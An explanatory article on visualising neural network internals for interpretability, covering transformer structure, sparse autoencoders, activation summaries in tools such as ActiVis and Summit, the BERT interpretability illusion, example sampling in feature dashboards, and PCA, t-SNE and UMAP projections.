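# Information visualisation in neural network interpretability: scalability, abstraction and interactivity

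## What neural networks contain and why researchers draw it

Information visualisation is the study of how to turn abstract data into pictures that people can explore and reason from. Unlike a coastline, abstract data such as a table of prices have no shape to copy, so a designer has to decide where to place them on the page and what the colours mean. Neural network interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network gets from its inputs to its outputs. The inside of a network is an extreme case of abstract data because it consists of millions or billions of unlabelled numbers.

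People draw these numbers to understand how a model reaches its decisions, to debug it, to compare it with other models, and to teach, according to *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018). Understanding is the most common aim, and safety work has since made it more pressing. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only a model's text may therefore catch fewer problems. Investigations of bad behaviour also often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

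### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a stack of layers, each containing many simple computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, weights of 3 and −4, no bias, and a function that turns negative totals into zero. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the activation is 2. Inputs of 2 and 2 give 6 − 8 = −2, which the function turns into an activation of 0.

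Training sets a network's weights, which then stay fixed, but the activations change with each input. A drawing of weights therefore shows the network itself, while a drawing of activations shows what the network did with particular inputs. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is commonly studied in interpretability research and has roughly 124 million weights.

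GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes that design in terms that interpretability researchers now commonly use. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. That vector is the start of the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to, so the stream at any position in the text is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a final step turns this sum into a score for every possible next token.

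Each layer of a transformer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads run in parallel and move information from one position in the text to another. The MLP contains the neurons and works on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues count the attention heads and the MLP as separate layers, but the usual count of 12 layers for GPT-2 small treats each pair as one.

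A head does its work in three steps:

1. It computes a short vector, the "value", from the residual stream at each position.
2. It takes a weighted average of the values at the current position and all earlier ones. The shares in that average make up the head's attention pattern, which differs from text to text.
3. It converts the average back to the size of the residual stream and adds it to the stream at the current position.

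In the fragment "Mary lent John her keys because he", an attention head might put most of its attention weight at "he" on "John", bringing information about John to the position where the model predicts the next word.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Activations are easy to record but much harder to interpret. A feature is a pattern or concept that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French or that a bracket is still open. Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes polysemantic attention heads as well. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron, though the obvious unit of computation, is a poor unit for human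 understanding.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. This is possible because a space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly so. A network could assign a feature to each of these directions, and the features would interfere only slightly as long as few were active at once. Researchers still dispute the hypothesis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that it was the wrong explanation for the image model that supplied its best-known evidence.

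A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model, which researchers train to separate the features again. It takes a vector x of the network's activations and rewrites it as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The encoder computes one number for each feature i in the dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

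Here eᵢ is the direction the encoder uses to detect feature i, cᵢ is a constant that sets how strongly x must match that direction, dᵢ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction, b is a fixed offset and m is the size of the dictionary. In the standard version, training keeps each dᵢ at a fixed length and minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ. The penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse.

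nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, uses formulas of the same form for transcoders, a variant that learns to reproduce what a component does with its input instead of copying the input. In the transcoders for the part of GPT-2 that sets attention patterns, only about 10 to 20 features are active on each token. The dictionary itself can be enormous, though. Sharkey and colleagues mention one for GPT-4 with 16 million entries. The reconstruction x̂ is also only approximate, so a picture of SAE features shows the second model's account of the network and may leave out part of what the network does.

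### How many numbers there are

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Each layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (768), a ratio that Elhage and colleagues call typical. Every neuron produces one activation per token, so one million tokens of text, about as much as seven or eight novels, produce about 37 billion activations.

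A 4K screen measures 3840 by 2160 pixels, or about 8.3 million in total. At one pixel per activation, a screen has room for 225 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, and the million tokens fill some 4,400 screens. Looking at each screen for ten seconds would take more than twelve hours, and these screens don't include the attention heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and can process 1,024 tokens at a time. For a passage of that length, each head's attention pattern has 524,800 shares, one for each pairing of a position with itself or an earlier position. All the heads together have about 76 million shares, which fill another nine screens for this one passage.

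GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards. Leaving out the neurons that matter least on a given token helps somewhat, but less as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number kept rises about twentyfold because the largest model has far more neurons.

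In a statement for a 2017 panel, Daniel Archambault wrote that automatic methods can handle far more raw data than a person can, and without a picture, but they find only the kinds of pattern that the chosen method allows for. A person at a display can notice something nobody thought to look for, within the limits of human sight and memory. *How do Recent Machine Learning Advances Impact the Data Visualization Research Agenda?*, by Ropinski, Archambault and colleagues, includes the statement with the other panellists' views.

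### Why a picture can beat a summary or a text

The statistician Francis Anscombe gave the classic demonstration in 1973. Anscombe's quartet consists of four small data sets, each with eleven pairs of x and y values. In all four, the mean of x is 9 and the mean of y is about 7.5. The variances agree closely, the correlation is about 0.82, and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x. When plotted, the four look nothing alike. The first is a loose cloud around the line, the second is a smooth curve, and the third is a straight line with one outlier above it. In the fourth, ten points form a vertical line and an eleventh, far to the right, determines the slope by itself.

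Mean activations can hide differences between neurons in the same way. A neuron that is weakly active on every token can have the same mean activation as one that is silent on 999 tokens out of a thousand and very strong on the remaining one. Histograms show the difference, but while Anscombe could plot all four of his data sets, 36,864 histograms are too many for anyone to look through.

In Anscombe's example, a summary discards information. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, explain that a picture can also help when it contains exactly the same information as a text. They call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in one can be inferred from the other, and computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A text and a diagram can be informationally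 equivalent without being computationally equivalent, because finding the relevant facts takes more work in one than in the other.

Larkin and Simon's main illustration is a problem with three pulleys, two weights and some ropes, all in balance. It takes seven steps of elementary physics to work out that the second weight is five times as heavy as the first. Larkin and Simon first wrote the problem as a list of formal sentences and counted how many items a simple search procedure would have to examine to solve it. It would have to examine 138, because facts about a rope and the pulley it runs over may be far apart in the list. They then indexed the same facts by location, as a diagram does. This put the facts for each step at the current location or right next to it, so almost no searching remained.

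The figure of 138 comes from an idealised procedure, not from timing people, so it is better evidence of where the saving comes from than of how large it is for a human reader. Larkin and Simon also stress that a diagram helps only those who know how to use it. A chess expert sees an open file, a column of empty squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees separate empty squares. This presumably applies to diagrams of neural networks too, which are unfamiliar to nearly everyone. In the pulley problem, nearness on the page corresponds to physical contact between a rope and a wheel, but a designer who draws a network has to decide what nearness will mean.

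### Visual encodings and the order of exploration

A visual encoding is the rule that assigns data values to visible properties such as position, length or colour. Some encodings are easier to read accurately than others. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, proposed the following order, from most to least accurate:

1. position along a common scale
2. position along identical scales that are not aligned
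3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

They left out hue and texture, which have no obvious order from small to large and suit categories better than quantities.

Cleveland and McGill tested part of this order in two experiments, with usable answers from 51 people in each. In one, participants looked at bar charts and estimated what percentage one marked bar or segment was of another. When the marked parts stood on a common baseline, participants could compare positions. When the parts were inside stacked bars and had no common baseline, participants had to compare lengths, and their average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large. The other experiment compared pie charts with ordinary bar charts. Errors for angles were 1.96 times those for positions, and the pie chart produced smaller errors in only 3 of 40 comparisons. Neither experiment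 covered area, volume or shading, for which the two statisticians based their proposed order on older psychophysical research and their own trials. A later paper, *An experiment in graphical perception*, included area and ranked it last, behind position, length, and angle and slope.

The screens full of activations above use one shaded pixel per value, which is the least accurate encoding in the list. Position would be more accurate but takes up more space. If a dot needs a strip 100 pixels high to show 100 different levels, the 4,400 screens become more than 440,000. Dense displays of activations usually use colour instead, which is reasonable for some purposes. Cleveland and McGill deny that graphs are mainly for conveying exact numbers, which they leave to tables. A heatmap can show that a whole band of layers becomes active at the end of each sentence, but it is a bad way to find out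 whether one activation is 20 or 30 per cent larger than another.

An encoding can also suggest things that are not in the data. Visualisation courses teach an "expressiveness principle", which Koop (2026) states as showing all of the data and nothing more. A chart should therefore not impose an order on categories that have none, such as neurons. Neuron 511 in a GPT-2 layer has no special relation to neuron 512, yet a heatmap in numerical order puts them side by side, and if both columns are bright, a viewer may well read them as a group.

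Even a good encoding doesn't determine what a viewer should look at first. The best-known advice on this is from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wrote in 1996 that a visualisation tool should offer an overview first, then zoom and filter, then details on demand. For a language model, the overview might be a map of all its features. The viewer would zoom in on one region, filter out the features that are inactive on a given prompt, and click on a remaining one to read the passages that activate it most. Shneiderman based the rule on experience designing such tools, and only user studies can show whether a particular tool helps. Following the rule also requires an overview, which someone has to invent for a neural network because it has no ready-made layout like a city's street plan.

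### Scalability, abstraction and interactivity

Three problems follow from all this, and they recur in nearly every attempt to visualise a network.

Scalability is the problem of having more data than a screen can show or a reader can take in. *Summit* (2019) presents a visualisation tool for image classifiers. It notes that much earlier work showed the strongest activations for a single image, and aims to summarise whole classes of images instead. A summary has to rank, sample, average or group the data, which can hide important differences. Anscombe's quartet, for example, consists of four datasets that have nearly identical summary statistics but look very different when plotted.

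The problem of abstraction is that the computation has no natural picture. Martin Wattenberg, another member of the 2017 panel, observed that some of the most successful models have millions of parameters and no clear division into modules. Even the coordinates can be arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave identically, although a plot of the stream's 768 coordinates would look completely different.

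Researchers can also draw the same computation in more than one way. Elhage and colleagues rewrite a simplified transformer, with one layer of attention heads and no MLP, as a sum of separate paths from input to output. With 12 heads there are 13 paths, one through each head and one that bypasses them all. The result is mathematically the same model and much easier to read. With 12 such layers, however, there are 13 to the power of 12 paths, or about 23 trillion, so any diagram has to merge or omit most of them.

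Interactivity is useful because people can't answer all their questions from a single view. An engineer whose model misclassifies a sentence may want to know which neurons were active, whether similar sentences fail too, and where in the model the activations for misclassified sentences start to differ from those for correctly classified ones. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) developed *ActiVis* for such work through design sessions with more than 15 researchers and engineers at Facebook. It combines a diagram of the model's operations, a matrix of neuron activations and a two-dimensional projection in which each dot is one input. The user can pick a point in the model, see its activations, and compare individual inputs with groups of inputs.

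## Summarising activations by ranking, sampling and averaging

The matrix in ActiVis is a small part of a larger table that has a row for every input and a column for every neuron. Each cell holds that neuron's activation on that input. Even for GPT-2 small, the full table is too large to look at, so a tool has to shrink it. It can keep only the inputs with the highest values in a column, sample inputs from the whole range of values, or average over a group of inputs.

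### One neuron and ten sentences

Take a made-up neuron in a language model and its activations on ten sentences:

| Sentence | Topic | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The striker scored in extra time. | football | 9.1 |
| United drew two-all at home. | football | 8.5 |
| The goalkeeper injured his knee. | football | 7.9 |
| Simmer the onions until soft. | cooking | 4.6 |
| Add a pinch of salt. | cooking | 4.2 |
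| Let the dough rest overnight. | cooking | 4.0 |
| Serve the soup with bread. | cooking | 3.6 |
| The train leaves at noon. | other | 0.6 |
| Her sister lives in Leeds. | other | 0.3 |
| It rained all week. | other | 0.0 |

Ranking shows the neuron's top-activating examples, the inputs on which its activation is highest. Here the top three are all about football, so a viewer who saw only these would call this a football neuron. The cooking sentences outnumber the football ones but are not in the top three.

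A tool that samples by activation range could divide the range from 0 to 9.1 into three bands of equal width and draw one sentence from each. The viewer would then see one sentence about football, one about cooking and one about something else. This would raise doubt about the football label, but the viewer couldn't tell from a single sentence in the middle band whether cooking is a second topic or an accident.

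The bands can also be quantiles, which hold equal numbers of inputs instead of having equal widths. The choice matters when weak activations far outnumber strong ones. If a neuron is active on 10,000 tokens but strongly active on only 50 of them, the top tenth contains 1,000 tokens, and a random sample of five from it misses all 50 about three times in four.

The average over all ten sentences is 4.3, which is typical of the cooking sentences but far from every football sentence. Averages by topic are much more informative: 8.5 for football, 4.1 for cooking and 0.3 for the rest. But someone has to sort the sentences by topic first. A badly chosen group, such as "United drew two-all at home" and "It rained all week", averages 4.25 and would look just like the cooking group in a display of averages.

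### ActiVis: averages over groups the user chooses

Kahng and colleagues let users of ActiVis define groups of inputs by almost any property, such as their correct label, a word they contain, a numerical attribute or the model's prediction. Each group takes up one row in the ActiVis matrix, just as a single input does, and a darker circle means a stronger activation.

Let A be the table of activations, and let S be a table with one row per input and one column per group, containing a 1 where the input belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. The product SᵀA gives the total activation of each neuron over each group, and dividing by the size of the group gives the average. In the example above, the cooking column of S has four ones, the total is 16.4 and the average is 4.1. The running time grows in proportion to the number of inputs and is roughly the time needed to test the model. Kahng and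 colleagues ran this calculation on data sets with as many as five million training examples.

The ActiVis paper illustrates the method with an imagined user whose model sorts questions into six types. The model often mistakes questions about numbers for requests for a description, and many of the questions it misclassifies begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" The user groups all the "What is" questions, sees no clear pattern in their average activations, and suspects that the model hasn't learned to tell them apart. This inference is weak, because averaging over several types of question would blur the pattern even if the model separated the types perfectly. Splitting the group by correct type, which ActiVis allows, would settle the matter.

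People at Facebook noticed the weakness of averages during the design work. One researcher asked for more detail on each neuron, and the team tried adding variances and distributions. Others warned that these summaries could also mislead, since they might miss patterns across many neurons. The team then added the projection, which places inputs with similar activations close together on a map.

Three engineers and data scientists later tried ActiVis on their own models for an hour each. One found neurons that were never active, and sentences with unrelated wording but very similar activations, and decided to change the training settings. The sessions did not compare ActiVis with another tool, so they are evidence that people could use it, but not that it led to better models.

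### Summit: counts over a whole class

ActiVis can show several layers side by side, but not which neurons in one layer drive which neurons in the next. *Summit* added a view of those connections for InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes). InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so its neurons are grouped into channels. All the neurons in a channel respond to the same pattern, each at a different place in the image, so a channel produces a grid of activations.

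Summit builds a small graph for each class in six steps:

1. For every image, it takes the highest activation in each channel. This records how strongly a pattern appears anywhere in the image and ignores where.
2. Within each layer, it scales an image's values so that they add up to 1, sorts the channels from strongest to weakest, and records channels from the top until they account for about 3 per cent of the total.
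3. For each class, it counts how many images recorded each channel. A high count marks a channel as important for that class.
4. It scores the influence of channels on one another. Before the network applies its fixed function, the grid of a channel is a sum of contributions, one from each channel in the layer before. Summit takes the highest value in each contribution as the influence of the earlier channel on the later one.
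5. For every later channel, it records the five most influential earlier channels in each image, and again counts the images in the class.
6. It joins the channels into one large graph, weights the connections by the counts from step 5, and extracts the most important part.

Step 2 uses a percentage because a fixed number, such as the top five channels, would include four unimportant channels when one dominated and leave out important ones when twenty were about equally strong. Taking the highest value in step 4 means that a channel that mainly suppresses another will hardly ever count as influential, because its contributions are negative.

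The full graph in step 6 typically has a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand connections. To shrink it, Summit uses personalised PageRank, a variant of Google's method for ranking web pages. Each channel's score is the share of time a random walker would spend there. The walker moves from channel to channel, taking heavily weighted connections more often, and occasionally jumps to a channel with a high count from step 3. Summit then selects channels in each layer, from the highest score down, until they hold about 7.5 per cent of that layer's total score. On a machine with eight graphics processors, the whole procedure took less than a day for all 1,000 classes.

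The best-known result concerns the tench, a yellow-brown fish that InceptionV1 classifies accurately. The early layers of its graph contain no channels for fish or water but many for fingers, hands and people. Channels for fish bodies and scales first appear in a middle layer, and none respond to eyes or fins. The developers checked the training photographs and found that most of them show a person holding up a catch. They compared this with the lionfish, which has venomous spines and which people don't usually hold. The lionfish graph contains no channels for people and few for parts of fish, but many for stripes and quills.

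Other classes gave less surprising results. Black bears and brown bears share most of their early channels but differ later in those for fur and face colour. When the developers compared classes by channel counts, horse-drawn carts resembled machines such as threshers and snowploughs in the early layers, animals such as bison and oxen in the middle layers, and machines again at the end.

The procedure also ranked five early-layer channels as important for many classes, although they were strongly active whatever the image showed. One of them responded to the edge of the picture. The developers removed these channels and ran everything again. Comparing each channel with its own usual level, instead of with the other channels in its layer, might have screened them out automatically. The tench graph also shows only what was active. It makes a reliance on hands plausible, and the photographs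 support that, but the developers did not report covering the hands to see whether the classifier still recognised the fish.

Both tools are now mainly of historical interest. They were made for classifiers, whose inputs come with a fixed set of labels to average or count over. Ordinary text has no such labels, so researchers who study language models have relied much more on ranking.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

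Researchers have usually interpreted a neuron in a language model by running the model over a large collection of text, listing the ten or twenty passages that activate the neuron most, and looking for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this interpretation can depend on the collection of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave 624,712 sentences from four data sets to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the final layer produces at the marker opening the sentence, and treated each number as a neuron.

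The top examples for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset. In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In passages from Wikipedia, they were sentences that began with a date, about a football stadium, the Battle of Britain and the band Queen. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Most readers who saw only one of these lists would have thought they had found the neuron's meaning.

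To find out how common this was, the team examined 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random directions (each mixing all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions) and 29 sets of ten randomly drawn sentences. Two people looked at each set of ten without knowing whether it contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions and 14 per cent of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four data sets.

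The top examples for a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, look just as meaningful as those for a single neuron, even though the network has no obvious reason to use such a mixture for anything. A clear pattern in a neuron's top-ten list is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent the pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. One is that each data set covers only a narrow range of language. The four sets occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier can usually identify which set a sentence came from. For example, in a two-dimensional space where a neuron's activation is the first coordinate, questions about songs might lie around (9, 10) and dated sentences around (9, −10). Both groups have an activation of about 9, so each may supply the top examples in its own data set,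 even though the groups are far apart and unrelated.

That explains why the patterns differ between data sets, but not why they exist. The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in a given direction are often neighbours, so they tend to resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. To test this, the team measured how closely the similarities among a neuron's top examples matched the similarities between those examples and their nearest neighbours in the full space. The match was closer for directions in which people had seen a pattern (mean score 0.026) than for the others (0.010). Both scores are low on a scale that runs to 1, so nearness is probably not the whole explanation.

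A few extreme sentences also recur. The most unusual 1 per cent of the Quora questions accounted for 48 per cent of all top-ten places. They aren't the main cause of the illusion, however, because it persisted without the most unusual 1 per cent and even without the most unusual 10 per cent.

The third cause is the people doing the looking. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another reported 40 patterns in 25.

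The team also found evidence that BERT's neurons do carry information. They sorted the sentences in each data set into fifths by activation and counted how often each of 915 words occurred in each fifth. If a neuron's activation were unrelated to a word, the word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across all five fifths about 1.7 per cent of the time. Within a single data set, this happened for between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs. For about 1.6 per cent of pairs, the frequency moved steadily in the same direction in all four data sets, which would almost never happen by chance. The words most often involved were common ones such as "can", "is" and "she", which the top examples did not suggest.

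### Sampling lower activations

The test with fifths worked because it used the whole range of activations, and later researchers also chose examples this way. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, note that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their top examples. They therefore divided each unit's range into 11 intervals of equal width and drew examples from all of them. An annotator who did not know which units were neurons and which were SAE features then scored how well a single explanation fitted the examples. The median score for neurons was zero, meaning that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. The contrast with BERT's 80 per cent is striking, although the two results aren't directly comparable because this model was a small transformer with one layer.

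Lower activations are harder to interpret, though. One SAE feature in the same work responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text and 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98 per cent when the activation is above 5 and falls to 25 per cent when the feature is barely active, so most examples from the bottom of the range would not be Arabic. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they have larger effects on the model's output. This follows almost directly from the mathematics in a one-layer model, but they concede that the argument is looser for larger models. It is a reason to discount the faintest activations, but much less of a reason to discount the cooking sentences in the example above, which are at about half the maximum.

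Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared ways of choosing examples on more than 500 SAE features. For each feature, a language model wrote a description from 40 short passages. Another model then used the description to judge which of 200 passages activate the feature. Half of the 200 were activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Descriptions based on top examples alone were less accurate on average than those based on random or evenly spread samples, and were least accurate on weak activations.

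For instance, one feature's top examples led to a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole range also turned up "buff" and "Buffy", the television character, and the accuracy of the description rose from 74 to 93 per cent. For another feature, the top examples worked better. They were clearly about food and leftovers, and the description was 89 per cent accurate. A random sample produced a vague description of prepositions and articles that was 54 per cent accurate, hardly better than guessing.

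The same work partly eases the concern raised by the random directions in BERT. Features from an SAE with random weights had a median accuracy of 54 per cent on this test, against 74 per cent for features from a trained SAE. This suggests that a test covering the whole activation range, including passages where the feature is inactive, can separate real structure from accidental patterns better than looking at only the ten top examples.

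Sampling by activation size works poorly for some neurons. In many recent models, a neuron computes a gate g and a second value u from its input, and its activation is Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ). Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged but never goes below about −0.28, so when g and u are both negative, the activation is positive but usually small. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model, whose highest activations, such as those on "door" and the end of "volcanoes", follow no obvious pattern. But in the 17 per cent of cases where g and u are both negative, the strongest examples are places where "again" is a likely next word, such as after "once". A list of top examples would never show these cases, and a sample of small positive activations would mix them with weak cases where g and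 u are both positive. Their tool groups examples by the signs of g and u before ranking them.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) assigns different concepts to different ranges of the same neuron's activation. Changing the activation only within a concept's range altered that concept and damaged others much less than switching off the whole neuron did. This suggests that the middle of the range can have a distinct function.

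### Using broader data

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several data sets. If a tool shows only the top-ranked examples, ranking each data set separately ensures that examples from all of them appear. When the team compared the top-ten lists of a neuron on two data sets, in 62 per cent of cases every example on one list had a higher activation than every example on the other. In those cases, a pooled top ten would come entirely from one data set and would not show the pattern in the other.

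Broader data helps with coverage. Paulo and colleagues ran a dictionary of 131,000 features over 10 million tokens of web text, and on average 15 per cent of the features were never active. A viewer using only that text would have no examples for those features. On the Pile, which is more varied and closer to the SAE's training data, 1 per cent were never active.

They also found that the choice between these two collections had little effect on how well the descriptions scored. This doesn't rule out an illusion in SAE features, because people also found clear patterns in BERT on nearly every data set, but the patterns differed between data sets. The relevant test is to write a description from one collection and score it on a very different one. Attention heads raise the same difficulty, since some behave differently on a narrow set of prompts than on ordinary text.

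### How current dashboards choose their examples

A feature dashboard is a page that collects information about one neuron or feature. Dashboards differ in how they sample examples. According to Gerstner and Schütze, the website Neuroscope (2022) shows only top activations, while Transformer Debugger (2024) shows examples from several quantile ranges, such as the top 0.1 per cent and the bottom 50 per cent. Their own tool, GLUScope, shows 16 texts for each combination of signs, drawn from a sample of about 20 million tokens. Each text can appear only once in a list, so one repetitive document cannot fill it.

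The largest collection of dashboards is probably Neuronpedia, a public website where users can search more than 50 million features and other directions. Its pages list a feature's top activations and its density, the share of tokens on which it is active. The density helps a viewer judge how much the examples leave out. One feature of Gemma 3 27B, related to sampling and data sets, is listed with a density of 0.453 per cent over 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each. It is therefore active on about 550,000 tokens, and twenty examples would show fewer than one in 27,000 of them.

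One of the site's methods for generating labels with AI uses only the 24 tokens around a feature's maximum activation and the words the feature makes most likely. One of its methods for scoring labels uses passages from different activation quantiles, plus passages where the feature doesn't activate. A label that fits only the strongest activations can therefore look convincing beside the top examples and still score poorly.

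The text from which examples are taken also varies. The Gemma 3 page uses two collections of conversations with chatbots, totalling about 122 million tokens. A page for the earlier Gemma 2 27B uses about 3 million tokens from the Pile, which mixes web pages, books, code and scientific papers. If similar features on the two pages have different top examples, the difference may come from the models or only from the text.

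## Projecting high-dimensional activations onto a plane

A projection keeps every row of the activation table and replaces its many columns with two, whereas ranking, sampling and averaging drop or merge rows. It maps n points, each a list of D numbers, to n positions on a plane, which a tool then draws as a scatter plot. In GPT-2 small, for example, the residual stream at one token is a point with D = 768. A point can also represent a sentence, an attention head or the direction of an SAE feature.

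Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest and simplest of the common methods. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA much more often than the newer t-SNE and UMAP. Designers of visualisation tools use t-SNE and UMAP more often than PCA. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2026), Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 visual analytics papers and found t-SNE in 75 and UMAP in 31.

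### PCA

PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, and then, among all directions at right angles to the first, the one in which they vary most. If u₁ and u₂ are these two directions, each of length 1, and x̄ is the mean of all the points, then point xᵢ goes to

yᵢ = (u₁ · (xᵢ − x̄), u₂ · (xᵢ − x̄))

The share of the variance that the plot keeps is the variance along u₁ and u₂ divided by the total variance in all D dimensions.

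The projection applies the same formula to every point, so the axes have a meaning, and the entries of u₁ show how much each neuron contributes to the horizontal position. This kind of projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so points 5 units apart on the plot are at least 5 units apart in the data. Points that coincide on the plot may still be far apart in the data, just as a lamp and the rug beneath it coincide on a floor plan.

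### t-SNE

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced a method that gives up on most distances in order to keep neighbours together. It works in five steps:

1. For each point i, it converts distances into probabilities, using a bell curve centred on that point:

   p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

   If σᵢ is 1 and the other points are at distances 1, 2 and 5, their probabilities are about 0.82, 0.18 and 0.000005.
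2. It chooses each σᵢ so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours. This number is the perplexity, which the user sets, usually between 5 and 50. Formally, it is 2 to the power of the entropy of the probabilities in bits.
3. It combines the two probabilities for each pair: pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.
4. It computes a second set of probabilities from the positions on the plot:

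   qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

5. Starting from random positions, it moves the points little by little to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

   KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The divergence is large when pᵢⱼ is large and qᵢⱼ is small, so separating two neighbours increases it much more than putting two distant points close together.

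The formula in step 4 has a heavier tail than a bell curve, meaning it falls off more slowly with distance. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room for points at moderate distances. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, but doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024. The heavy tail lets moderately distant points move further out. With σᵢ = 1, and ignoring the denominators, points 1, 2 and 3 units apart in the data match best when they are 0.8, 2.5 and 9.4 units apart on the plot. The white gaps between clusters in a t-SNE plot therefore come partly from the formula.

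### UMAP

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derived from topology, amounts in practice to building a graph and then drawing it. The graph links each point to its k nearest neighbours, with weights

wᵢⱼ = exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d is the distance in the data, ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, and UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the weights of the k links add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP then merges the weights for the two directions into one, μᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ − wᵢⱼwⱼᵢ, so that two weights of 0.5 become 0.75.

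On the plot, the closeness of two points is νᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ), where a and b depend on how tightly the user allows points to pack. UMAP looks for positions that minimise the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights:

Σ [μᵢⱼ log(μᵢⱼ / νᵢⱼ) + (1 − μᵢⱼ) log((1 − μᵢⱼ) / (1 − νᵢⱼ))]

The first term penalises strongly linked points that end up far apart, and the second penalises unlinked points that end up close together. The program pulls linked points towards each other and pushes each point away from a random sample of the others, which is much faster than comparing every pair. McInnes and colleagues laid out 3 million word vectors in about 200 minutes, compared with several days for a fast version of t-SNE.

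### Why some loss is unavoidable

If n vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, then by Pythagoras every pair is √2 apart. A plane can hold at most three points that are all the same distance apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A two-dimensional plot of four or more such vectors therefore has to show some pairs as closer than others, even though all the pairs are equally far apart.

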